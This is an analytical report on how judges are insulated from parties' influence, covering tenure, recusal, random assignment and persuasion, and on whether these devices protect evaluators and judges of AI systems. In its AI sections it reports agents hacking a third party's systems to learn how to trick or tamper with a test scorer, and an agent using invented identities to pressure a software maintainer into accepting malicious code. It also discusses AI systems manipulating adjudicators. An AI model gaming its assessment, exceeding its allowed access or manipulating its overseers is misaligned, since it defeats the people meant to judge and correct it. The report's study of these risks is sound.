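# How judges are insulated from those they judge, and whether it works when the party is an AI system

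## What it means to insulate a judge

Courts, juries, regulators and auditors decide how general rules apply to particular people and organisations. Those parties have a stake in the decision, and some have the means to influence whoever makes it. Legal systems guard against this with measures such as secure tenure, random assignment of cases, isolation of jurors and bans on private conversation with one side. The party being judged may be a defendant, a company or a government, and now it may also be an AI system whose conduct a court, an agency or an outside evaluator has to assess.

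This report uses "judge" broadly to mean anyone with authority to decide how a norm applies to a party. *The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct 2002* (2002), an international code from the Judicial Group on Strengthening Judicial Integrity, defines a judge as "any person exercising judicial power, however designated". The definition used here is wider and also covers jurors, agency adjudicators, auditors and the evaluators of AI systems. A party is the person, organisation or AI system whose conduct is in question, or whose interests depend on the decision.

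Insulation is an institutional arrangement that prevents or limits a party's influence on the judge outside the open proceeding, or through sheer volume of argument within it. The definition excludes ordinary advocacy. A government that argues its own case in court puts pressure on the judge, but the rules of the legal system accept that kind of pressure, as Ríos-Figueroa and Staton note in *An Evaluation of Cross-National Measures of Judicial Independence* (2012). The other side can see and answer such advocacy, but it cannot see influence exerted outside the proceeding or answer an overwhelming quantity of argument.

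Neudorf, in *Judicial Independence*, finds the reason for insulating judges as far back as Thomas Hobbes. On this account, people who enter a peaceful society give up the right to decide their own disputes, so they need a third party to do it. A judge remains a third party only while she avoids close connections with the disputants and the issue.

### Independence, impartiality and accountability

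A judge is independent when her position frees her from control by those who can appoint, pay, punish or remove her. Canadian courts require at least security of tenure, financial security, and the court's control over administrative matters that bear directly on judging, according to the Department of Justice Canada's summary of the case law in *Section 11(d)*.

Impartiality means having no stake in the case at hand and no leaning toward one party. The same Canadian case law treats it as a state of mind, which is hard to observe, so courts also ask whether a judge appears impartial to an outsider. Under the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Findlay v United Kingdom* (1997), a tribunal must be free of personal bias and must also offer enough guarantees to exclude legitimate doubt about its impartiality. English courts ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a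 real possibility of bias.

A judge is accountable to the extent that others can impose consequences on her for how she does her job. Insulation tends to reduce accountability, because anyone who can impose those consequences can also use them to influence her.

Lawyers often confuse independence with impartiality, as *The Rule Against Bias* (Groves 2009) observes, which usually does little harm. But a judge can have either without the other, as *The Dual Rationale of Judicial Independence* (Gélinas 2011) points out. *When not to sit* (Cooper 2007) describes an English case that comes close to impartiality without independence. A doctor sat on the tribunal that reviewed a patient's detention under the Mental Health Act, although she worked for the hospital trust that was detaining him. The Court of Appeal let her sit. It found nothing to suggest that the trust had a particular interest in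 the outcome or could reward or punish her for the decision.

The reverse case is harder. Suppose nobody can dismiss a judge or cut her salary, but she gets all her news from a paper owned by one of the parties, a company. She has no shares in the company, has never met its managers, and would sincerely say that she has no view about it. Yet most of what she believes about the company, its rivals and its critics comes from its own paper.

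*Judicial Independence* (Cameron, 2002) treats independence as causal and always relative to a named actor, so a judge may be independent of the president but not of a wealthy litigant. To test for it, an observer varies what the actor wants, holds everyone else's wishes constant, and checks whether outcomes change accordingly. Only cases in which the actor and the judge want different things are informative. When both want the same result and get it, the judge may have decided freely, the actor may have dictated the result, or the actor may have shaped what the judge wanted beforehand. To the extent that the paper influences the newspaper judge, her views will have moved toward the owner's before the hearing starts, so she will produce few informative cases, and her record will look like that of a free judge who happens to agree with him.

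Whether this judge counts as independent depends on the definition. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton describe one common view, on which a judge is independent when her decisions reflect her own preferences, as this judge's do. But she does not meet the Bangalore code's requirement that a judge be free of extraneous influences, "direct or indirect, from any quarter". It is clearer to use "independence" only for the question of who controls her position. In that sense she is fully independent, but her impartiality is in doubt, and no amount of extra job security would remove that doubt.

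Her tenure also makes the problem harder to correct. Reading a newspaper is not misconduct, and nobody may remove her for how she rules. A judge on a short renewable term might eventually lose her seat, though whoever decided on renewal would have power over her.

Formal rules are weak evidence of how judges behave. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton compared 13 cross-national indicators, some of which record rules such as length of tenure while others try to capture actual independence. The two groups correlated weakly at best, and in some pairings negatively. Poor measurement may explain some of this. The rule-based indicators do not correlate strongly even with one another, and a timid court can look independent if it avoids cases in which the government would defy it. Cameron similarly judged formal protections neither necessary nor sufficient for independence, noting that strong presidents in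 Argentina fired high court judges at will despite legal prohibitions. He thought the protections were useful mainly because they draw clear lines, so voters can see when a government crosses one. All of this evidence concerns government pressure on courts, not measures such as random assignment or page limits.

### The routes to a judge

A party can reach a judge by nine routes, and legal systems have at least one device against each.

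| Route | What the party exploits | Device |
|---|---|---|
| Her job and pay | Power over dismissal, promotion or salary | Secure tenure and a protected salary |
| Her stake in the outcome | Money, family or a shared cause | Recusal, her withdrawal from the case |
| Her earlier role in the case | Commitment to a view she formed as investigator or advocate | Separation of investigators from adjudicators |
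| The choice of who judges | The chance to steer the case to a friendly judge | Random assignment and selection by lot |
| Her identity | Knowledge of whom to threaten or pay | Anonymity |
| Private contact | A conversation that the other side cannot hear | Bans on *ex parte* contact, meaning contact with one side alone |
| Her tools and surroundings | What she reads, hears and works with | Sequestration (physical isolation of jurors), limits on publicity and research, rules on her own software |
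| The volume of argument | Her limited time and attention | Page and time limits |
| The need to win over only one person | A single point of failure | Panels |

A judge may have a stake in a case, or an earlier role in it, without any effort from the party. The other routes to influencing a judge require somebody to act, and in Peru in the 1990s one man used several of them at once. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) reconstructs the methods of Vladimiro Montesinos, President Alberto Fujimori's secret-police chief, from the receipts and videotapes he kept of his bribes. By 1997 the government had moved 73 percent of the judiciary to "provisional" posts from which it could dismiss them. Montesinos had some power to allocate judges to cases in the lower courts, so he could give a sensitive case to a friend. He also met judges in private, and one video shows him offering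 a Supreme Court justice the presidency of the National Elections Board and an extra $10,000 a month. Another judge negotiated jobs for his wife and son. Because the Supreme Court decided by majority, Montesinos needed three judges out of five.

The same government tried some terrorism suspects before hooded judges to protect the judges from reprisals. The hoods could hide a judge's identity from the Shining Path insurgents, but hardly from the government that ran the courts. This illustrates Cameron's point about named actors, that a device can insulate a judge from some parties without insulating her from others.

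There are now more ways to influence a judge through tools and surroundings than there were then. Satterthwaite (2025), the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, reported to the General Assembly in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* that individual judges already use AI tools in their work.

### Targeted and pool-wide influence

The routes also differ in how much it costs a party to reach each additional judge. The total cost of targeted influence, such as a bribe or a threat, rises with each person reached. Pool-wide influence reaches every potential judge for about the cost of reaching one. Publicity is the traditional example, and a widely used AI system is a newer one. If a bribe costs $10,000 per judge and a broadcast costs $100,000 however many judges are watching, the broadcast is the cheaper way to reach more than ten judges.

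Montesinos's accounts show what he paid for both kinds. According to McMillan and Zoido, judges on the higher courts mostly received $5,000 to $10,000 a month, while Channel 4, the television channel with the largest audience, received $1.5 million a month, enough to pay 150 to 300 judges. Montesinos needed far fewer, and paid all the judges a total of perhaps $250,000 a month, which McMillan and Zoido call a guess because their data on judges are incomplete. If only a few dozen people matter and a briber knows who they are, he does better to pay them individually. Montesinos bought the channel to reach viewers other than the judges. "It reaches 2 million people," he said, which works out to 75 cents per person a month.

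The comparison has limits. A bribe more or less buys a ruling, while a broadcast can only influence what viewers believe, and many will not change their minds. The prices also reflect bargaining power. Any one of the big channels could have exposed Montesinos, so each could demand more money, whereas he could replace a judge who asked too much with a cheaper one.

That last fact explains why several of the devices work. Suppose a court has ten judges and draws one by lot after the party would have to pay any bribe. A party that bribes one judge has a one-in-ten chance of getting the right one, and must bribe all ten to be certain. Each extra bribe also raises the risk of exposure. If each judge had a 5 percent chance of reporting the approach, all ten approaches would stay secret only about 60 percent of the time. A broadcaster faces neither problem, because all ten judges have seen the programme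 and publicity is usually lawful. A panel also gives less protection against a broadcaster, because three judges who watched the same channel may lean the same way.

### Why appeal is a different kind of protection

All the devices in the table keep influence away from the judge before the decision. After the decision, an appeal lets a higher court read the record and the reasons and correct what it finds wrong.

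Appeal therefore catches influence only when there is evidence of it. A judge who has taken money can still write a competent opinion, particularly if the case turns on which witness to believe, where appeal courts usually defer to the person who heard the evidence. The newspaper judge's opinion would reveal even less, because her reasons would be honest. The losing side can complain of a connection only if it learns of one, and it can then use an appeal to enforce the other devices. Cooper describes a 2006 case in which an English trial judge had known a potential witness for 30 years and declined to step aside. The Court of Appeal held that he should have done so, and that inconvenience, cost and delay did not count against the principle.

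A party can reach appeal judges by the same nine routes as any other judge. Montesinos's three votes out of five were on the highest court, and a party with a majority there can lose in every lower court and still win on appeal. Influence over the whole pool of judges is also hard to correct on appeal, because the appeal judges may well read the same newspaper as the judge they are correcting.

### The objection that insulation has costs

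Critics have long objected that insulated judges may become unaccountable. Cameron quotes the political scientist David Scott Yamanishi, who argues that independence leaves judges freer to follow their own preferences, and that nothing about being a judge ensures those preferences are good. Judges who are free of the government therefore may or may not protect property and civil rights. Cameron illustrates this with the US Supreme Court of 1895, which struck down the federal income tax, a reform its majority regarded as an assault on a well-ordered economy. People will disagree about whether insulation worked well in that case, depending on their view of the income tax.

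Cameron finds the objection hard to rebut and makes a more modest claim instead. In a liberal democracy, the people who become judges will mostly have acceptable values, and a somewhat independent court can delay an overreaching government long enough to matter. This seems right, but the second point concerns courts as a check on the other branches of the state. Gélinas separates that purpose from justice between the parties in a particular case. An auditor or an AI evaluator serves only the latter purpose, so the case for insulating her depends more on how well she was chosen.

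The usual compromise is to hold judges accountable for their conduct but not for their rulings. The Bangalore Principles presuppose institutions that maintain judicial standards and are "themselves independent and impartial". Such institutions help with judges who take gifts or never finish a case, but they are also judges in the wide sense, and a party could try to influence them too.

The other half of the objection is that insulation leaves judges ill-informed. Courts have generally refused to take insulation that far. Canadian law does not require a juror's mind to be a blank slate, and the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC, 2021) headed part of a paper on judicial impartiality "An open mind not an empty one". English courts have let a judge who refused permission to appeal sit on the full appeal after another judge granted permission, reasoning that thinking people can change their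 minds. In a disability-benefit case that Cooper discusses, the House of Lords allowed a doctor to sit on a tribunal although she also wrote reports on other claimants for the agency whose decision was under challenge. Baroness Hale, one of the judges, argued that expertise on the tribunal improves its decisions and reduces the need for outside experts.

The aim is to block the party's influence on the judge without blocking knowledge, which is easy when the two arrive separately. A ban on private meetings, for example, deprives her of almost nothing she could not learn in open court. It is harder when the party owns her newspaper, because the same pages carry its influence and the news. She loses little by giving the paper up if she can switch to another. But if the party controls nearly all of them, as Montesinos nearly did with Peruvian television, she can escape its influence only by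 knowing less.

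## What is different when the party is an AI system

### Why AI systems need outside judges

The developer of an AI system has to specify what it should do but cannot foresee every situation in which it will act. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this to the problem of incomplete contracts, which economists and lawyers have studied for decades. A complete contract would set out what each side owes in every possible situation. People rarely write one because they cannot think of everything, drafting is costly, and some facts are hard to prove in court. A reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training, has gaps for much the same reasons.

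Their main example is a robot that earns its reward by moving boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function does not mention vases. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase. She knows that her employer, a court or her neighbours would hold her responsible for breaking it, so her contract in effect includes an unwritten term about vases. People are willing to sign incomplete contracts because they expect a neutral process to fill the gaps.

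Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need similar outside support if they are to act as the people affected would want. A system would have to predict which actions a community would condemn, and count that against a plan. A fixed list of values would not be enough, because breaking a vase while moving boxes may be fine if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, and terrible if the vase is sacred. Somebody has to settle the hard cases, and the paper leaves open whether robots would need specialised legal institutions to do so. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) now includes the design of institutions that penalise unacceptable behaviour by AI agents.

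All this works only if the interpreters are neutral. An employer who controls the court can have it read almost anything into a contract, so the worker would be foolish to sign. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mostly assume neutrality, although they mention that advanced systems might manipulate humans.

In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose that AI systems respect rights against interference, such as the rights to life and property. They define a violation as whatever a particular adjudication system would judge to be one. The AI system learns to predict those judgments and subtracts a penalty from the value of any plan that risks a violation. Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that this gives the system an incentive to manipulate the adjudicators.

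Suppose a plan is worth 100 points to the system and an adverse ruling subtracts 500. If the adjudicators have a 50 percent chance of condemning the plan, its expected value is 100 − 250 = −150, and the system drops it. If a persuasive explanation would lower that chance to 10 percent, the expected value rises to 100 − 50 = +50, and the plan becomes worth carrying out even though it is just as harmful. This can happen without any hostility toward the judges, as long as the system's reward depends on their decisions.

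Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest some partial remedies. Adjudicators could use AI tools to detect deception. Later adjudicators, with better tools and more knowledge of the consequences, could revise earlier rulings, so a system that deceives the current panel risks a penalty from a more capable one. They also sketch a scheme in which the system describes its plans but carries out only some of them, chosen at random. Future adjudicators could then assess the plans that were not carried out, through which the system would not have influenced the world. They still regard the problem as open because a system might influence the later adjudicators too.

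Capture might also do more damage when the party is an AI system than in an ordinary court. Bajgar and Horenovsky would use past rulings to train AI systems. If one system persuades an adjudicator to make a bad ruling, other systems could learn from that ruling that the conduct is acceptable.

### Who judges AI systems today

In court, the party is normally the company that developed or operates the system. Bajgar and Horenovsky likewise expect national law to hold manufacturers and operators accountable. A judge who hears a lawsuit about a chatbot therefore deals with a familiar kind of party, a company with lawyers and money. Unusually, though, she may use the company's product every day, perhaps for her own work.

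Outside court, people judge the system itself. Evaluators test what a model can do, auditors check a developer's claims about it, and regulators may have to decide whether to allow its use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models to find risks before they reach the public, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) discusses registration schemes for advanced models and for autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Such schemes would presumably require more such decisions.

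An evaluator's position differs from a trial judge's, whether or not she is independent of the developer. She usually has to interact with the system to judge it, so nobody can simply forbid contact between them. She also depends on it for information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the capacity to get one's preferred choice in practice. An evaluator may have the right to fail a model and still lack real authority if the model's behaviour under test misleads her.

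Influence can start with the developer or with the system. A company might instruct its model to argue for lighter regulation, or a model might try to sway an evaluator without being told to, because that helps it complete its task. The two cases differ greatly in law and ethics, but the judge needs protection in both.

### Speed, persuasiveness and presence

Three properties make an AI party unusual, and each is measurable.

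A party's speed consists of its throughput, which is how much text or argument it can deliver in a given time, and its response time, which is how long it takes to reply. High throughput matters most when the judge has little time to read or check what she receives.

Persuasiveness is the average change in attitude that a party causes, compared with a control group. Suppose people rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, and their average rises from 40 to 55 after they talk to an AI system. If the average in a similar group that chatted about something irrelevant rose from 40 to 42, the system's effect is 13 points. This effect doesn't measure how many decisions the system changes. After a 13-point shift, a judge who started at 20 still rejects the claim, while one who started at 45 may now accept it.

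Presence is the share of potential judges who are in regular contact with the system, say at least once a week. It depends on the system and the pool of judges. If 30 percent of a court's judges use a party's chatbot every week, a randomly drawn panel of three has about a 66 percent chance of including at least one user (1 − 0.7³). If 80 percent do, the chance that all three are users is about 51 percent.

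Figures on how present AI systems are in judges' lives are crude. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week. That number covers all chatbots and the general public, so it does not give the share of judges who use any particular one. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a report by the internet company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. That figure is even less useful here, because much of that traffic involves no conversation. A court or an agency could get a much better figure by asking its own staff.

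Human parties can have any one of these properties. A large law firm can overwhelm a judge with filings, a good advocate can be very persuasive, and the newspaper owner in the earlier example reaches every judge who reads his paper. But the newspaper prints the same article for everyone, and the advocate can talk to only so many people. An AI system can hold a separate conversation with every potential judge in the pool and respond to each one's doubts, at little extra cost per judge.

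### Evidence on persuasiveness

Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested AI systems against skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three, each participant rated her agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI model that argued for the position, and then rated her agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral, non-political topic. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information.

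The human persuaders had strong incentives. Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople were the best performers in a separate tournament with 1,154 entrants. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

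| Human persuaders | Number | Attitude shift against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters' row compares them with the AI models in the same experiment. By that method, the AI models led the debaters before coaching by 6.0 points. Pooling the AI results from all three experiments gives a lead of 4.6 points. The AI models were clearly ahead either way. The best individual human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI average in the first two experiments. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24 to 34 percent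 for the human groups.

During the eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their past conversations had changed the participant's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their average effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance.

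Limiting the AI models to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed worked much better. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models had written 294 words in under a second. In the condition with these limits, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6. The conversations had about as many turns as before, so the unrestricted models had not won simply by keeping people talking.

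This result is the most useful one for protecting judges, because it suggests that the advantage comes from something an institution could limit, as courts already do with page limits. But the experiment changed length and speed together, so it cannot show whether limiting length alone would be enough.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the explanation is the number of factual claims. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed models about 12. Across the 13 groups of humans and AI models in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent.

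The number of claims probably does not fully explain persuasion. The coached debaters added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed models made more than twice that many and were no more persuasive. The researchers also did not vary the number of claims on its own, and their data cannot show why it predicts persuasion. Each claim may persuade a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

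Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Thirty-seven claims in a 14-minute conversation is about one every 23 seconds, which leaves little time to look anything up.

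The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked about Save the Children with either an AI model or a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. A pound is a small stake, but the result at least shows that the effect goes beyond survey answers.

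Most of the effect wore off. When 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the same positions again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. If a judge ruled months after a single conversation, most of its effect would therefore have faded. The effect might not fade for a judge who talks to the system every week, which makes regular contact more worrying than any single conversation, though nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

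### Whether judges would respond in the same way

There seems to be no comparable experiment on judges, auditors or regulators. The participants in these experiments were paid online volunteers with no duty to get the answer right and no need to give reasons. Professional judges have more practice at resisting arguments and usually know more about the subject. Knowledge helped a little in the experiments, where the AI's lead was 7.0 points among participants at the 25th percentile of prior knowledge of the issue and 5.4 points among those at the 75th.

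The conversations also had no opponent to answer the AI's claims, whereas in court the other party would have good reason to point out false ones. An opponent with a similar AI system could do so quickly, although the judge would then have twice as much to read. The results therefore apply best where there is no opponent, such as in an evaluator's session with a model or a judge's private use of a chatbot.

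Human advocates may also do better in court than in these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A lawyer can spend weeks writing a brief before filing it, so an AI's faster typing gives it less of an advantage in court. The conversations were also all in text between strangers, and the researchers name courtrooms as one setting where a human's standing and rapport might count for more.

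My guess is that judges are harder to sway than these participants, but not immune. Even a much smaller effect could matter in a close case.

### AI agents that acted on their judges

In 2026, AI agents in two tests acted without permission to influence an assessment or a gatekeeper. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarised the findings in a post of the same title. In their written reasoning, the agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that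 they could trick it or tamper with it.

This case shows that agents will go to great lengths to find out how they will be assessed. It didn't involve persuasion, because the scorer was a computer program, and Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A human party to a lawsuit also studies its judge, but usually knows that breaking into a third party's computers would make things worse.

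The incident at AISI involved a person. During a cybersecurity test in the same month, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, so they are judges in the broad sense used here. The agent researched them and used several invented online identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. This combined several of the routes to a judge. A maintainer can discount what one stranger wants, but several who agree look like independent support. A rule against private contact with a party would not help much if the judge cannot tell that the identities all belong to the same party.

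The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but thought that several cases had come close and that human vigilance had prevented it. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. Only 10 of the 122 runs involved unsanctioned action on the live internet, and most of the serious conduct came from one agent. AISI could not establish how far that agent understood that it was dealing with real people, since it may have believed that the maintainer was part of the test.

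## Secure tenure and salary

A party that cannot persuade a judge may still be able to get her dismissed. Governments can do this directly because they usually appoint and pay her, while other parties need influence with whoever does. Secure tenure prevents anyone from dismissing her before a set date except for serious misconduct or incapacity, and a protected salary prevents anyone from cutting her pay while she serves.

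### The incentive calculation

Suppose a judge earns $200,000 a year, has ten years left to serve and could earn $120,000 a year elsewhere. Losing her post would cost her $800,000. If a ruling against the government raises her chance of dismissal by 5 percentage points, its expected cost to her is $40,000. She will rule against the government only if following the law is worth more than $40,000 to her. In a close case, she may not notice the trade-off and may find the government's argument a little more convincing.

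Tenure lowers the added chance of dismissal. If that chance falls to 0.1 percent, the expected cost falls to $800, which most judges would ignore. Salary also needs protection, because a government that could cut the judge's pay to $50,000 could probably make her resign without dismissing her.

The threat of retaliation influences a judge according to how likely she believes it is. When a government dismisses one judge over a ruling, her colleagues revise their estimates of their own risk. A public dismissal can therefore influence a whole court, while a private threat targets only the judge who receives it.

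Guarantees of tenure and salary don't protect a judge from the influence of possible rewards. If she hopes for a promotion, or for a lucrative job after she leaves the bench, she could lose that chance by ruling in a way that displeases whoever can offer it.

### From the Act of Settlement to Article III

The Stuart kings of England often appointed judges "during pleasure", which meant the king could dismiss them at will. James II dismissed about a dozen in a reign of less than four years. The Act of Settlement 1701 gave judges fixed salaries and tenure during good behaviour. It made them much more independent of the Crown than of Parliament, because it allowed their removal if both Houses asked for it. These clauses took effect only in 1714, and until Parliament changed the law in 1761, judges' commissions still lapsed when the monarch died.

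Judges in the American colonies did not get the same protection, which was one of the complaints against George III in the Declaration of Independence. Article III of the US Constitution therefore lets federal judges hold office "during good Behaviour" and bars Congress from reducing their pay while they serve. Removing a judge requires impeachment by the House of Representatives and conviction by two-thirds of the Senate.

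Alexander Hamilton defended these rules in the *Federalist Papers*, essays written to win support for the Constitution. In number 78 he argued that judges with temporary appointments would defer to whoever could reappoint them. They would try to please the president or Congress if either held that power, and would seek popularity if the people held it. In number 79 he argued, about judges' pay, that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will."

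Hamilton also explained why Congress may raise judges' salaries but may not change a president's during his term. A president serves for four years, but a judge may serve for life, long enough for inflation to make a fixed salary inadequate. Congress still has some power over judges, because it can decline to raise their salaries. With inflation at 3 percent, a frozen salary loses about a quarter of its value in ten years.

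Klerman and Mahoney (2005), in *The Value of Judicial Independence*, tested whether investors valued the English reforms. They looked for abnormal returns, which are share-price movements beyond those the market's usual behaviour would predict, at key moments in the passage of eighteenth-century laws on judges' tenure and pay. The early legislation on tenure during good behaviour coincided with large and statistically significant gains. Other statutes, including those raising salaries, had positive but mostly insignificant effects. This evidence is indirect because it measures investors' expectations, not judges' rulings. The market then had only a handful of companies, and the Act of Settlement also secured a Protestant succession to the throne, which investors may have welcomed for its own sake.

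### Life terms, single terms and renewable terms

A judge with a life term does not need to please anyone to stay in office. But a poor or declining judge can remain for decades, and each appointment becomes worth fighting over.

A single fixed term limits that damage without creating a renewal decision. Judges of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court serve for twelve years and cannot serve again. The European Court of Human Rights replaced renewable six-year terms with single nine-year terms in 2010. The prospect of a later job can still influence judges, particularly those who leave in mid-career.

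Judges on renewable terms risk losing office when their terms end, and the threat becomes more pressing as renewal approaches. Researchers can therefore study the effect of this threat by comparing a judge's decisions early and late in her term.

In *Accountability and Coercion*, Huber and Gordon (2004) studied how elections affect sentencing, using 22,095 criminal cases from Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Trial judges there face a yes-or-no vote every ten years, and different judges face it in different years, which helps separate the effect of an election from general sentencing trends. Sentences grew harsher as a judge's own election approached. Huber and Gordon attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to this effect, an average of roughly 30 to 45 days per case. Their explanation is that voters know little about judges' work but are more likely to hear of a sentence that seems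 too light than one that seems too heavy.

*Crime, Punishment, and Politics* (Berdejó and Yuchtman 2013) found a similar pattern in Washington State, where judges serve four-year terms. Sentences for serious crimes were about 10 percent longer at the end of the electoral cycle than at the beginning. Judges also exceeded the state's sentencing guideline range 50 percent more often.

Even if judges ought to respond to public opinion, as a supporter of judicial elections might argue, that would justify harsher sentences throughout the term. It would not justify keeping a robber in prison longer because his hearing fell shortly before an election.

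Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, added data from more states and found cycles in some but not in others. The difference seemed to depend on how competitive the elections were, which makes sense because a judge who expects no challenger has little reason to fear losing.

Reappointment by politicians creates a different bias, which Hamilton also predicted. Shepherd (2009), in *Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?*, examined nearly all state supreme court decisions from 1995 to 1998 and found that judges who needed a governor or legislature to reappoint them were more likely to side with those branches in litigation.

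Mexico has switched to electing its whole national judiciary. A constitutional amendment in 2024 ended the terms of sitting judges early, and in June 2025 voters chose all nine members of a smaller Supreme Court, about half of the other federal judges and many state judges. Turnout was about 13 percent. Supreme Court justices cannot serve a second term, but most other federal judges serve nine years and may run again. Their first re-election campaigns are years away, so nobody can yet repeat the Washington study there. But the amendment has already shown that constitutional tenure does not protect judges from a majority large enough to amend the constitution.

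### Why written protections often fail

Feld and Voigt's *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence* (2003) compared formal rules with practice before Ríos-Figueroa and Staton did. It used one index based on legal texts and another based on practice, including how long judges on the highest court actually served and whether governments removed them early. Across 57 countries, faster economic growth was associated with independence in practice but not with independence in law. Growth may also help sustain independent courts, so the correlation does not show which causes the other.

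*Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (Melton and Ginsburg, 2014) examined whether written protections make judges more independent in practice, including constitutional statements of independence, tenure and salary guarantees, and rules on appointment and removal. Only the appointment and removal rules did, and they worked in combination. This makes sense, because a government that cannot remove judges can still choose loyal ones, while one that shares the power to choose them can still dismiss those it dislikes. The finding also suggests that a life term offers little protection unless removal is difficult.

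### *Trump v. Slaughter* and agency judges

Many people who decide disputes for the US government work in agencies, and their job security comes from statutes rather than Article III of the Constitution. One statute allowed the president to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another commissioner in March 2025 without claiming any of these grounds.

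The U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that protecting Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioners from dismissal without cause is unconstitutional, overruling *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld that protection. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to dismiss those who exercise it for him. It counted the FTC's in-house adjudication as executive power, along with its rulemaking and lawsuits, so an official who does a judge's work can still count as the president's subordinate.

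The Court left open whether judges of the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, which are outside Article III, may keep their protection from removal. The dissenting justices asked why the majority's logic would spare them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court also did not explicitly address "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official, though that category matters most for ordinary agency judges.

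Administrative law judges, who hear cases within agencies, have two layers of protection. An agency can remove one only if the Merit Systems Protection Board finds good cause after a hearing, and by statute the president can remove the Board's members only for cause. The Justice Department declared these restrictions unconstitutional in February 2025 (JURIST, *US DOJ finds removal restrictions for administrative law judges unconstitutional*, 2025). A federal district court in Washington, DC, later reached the same conclusion about administrative law judges at the National Labor Relations Board (CBIA, *Court Finds Administrative Law Judge Job Protections Unconstitutional*, 2026).

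*Slaughter* also puts the outer layer of protection in doubt. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) notes that the dissent included the Merit Systems Protection Board among the agencies whose protections are now uncertain. If the president can dismiss Board members at will, an agency judge's good-cause protection depends on officials who don't have that protection.

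Three months before *Slaughter*, the Board ruled against two immigration judges, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, whom the Justice Department had dismissed in February 2025. It held that "no entity, including Congress or the Board, may place restrictions" on the president's power to remove them, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*. At the time, the Board had two members, both Republicans, because Trump had fired its only Democrat, Bloomberg Tax's *Immigration Judge Firings Upheld in Boost for Trump Worker Cuts* reports.

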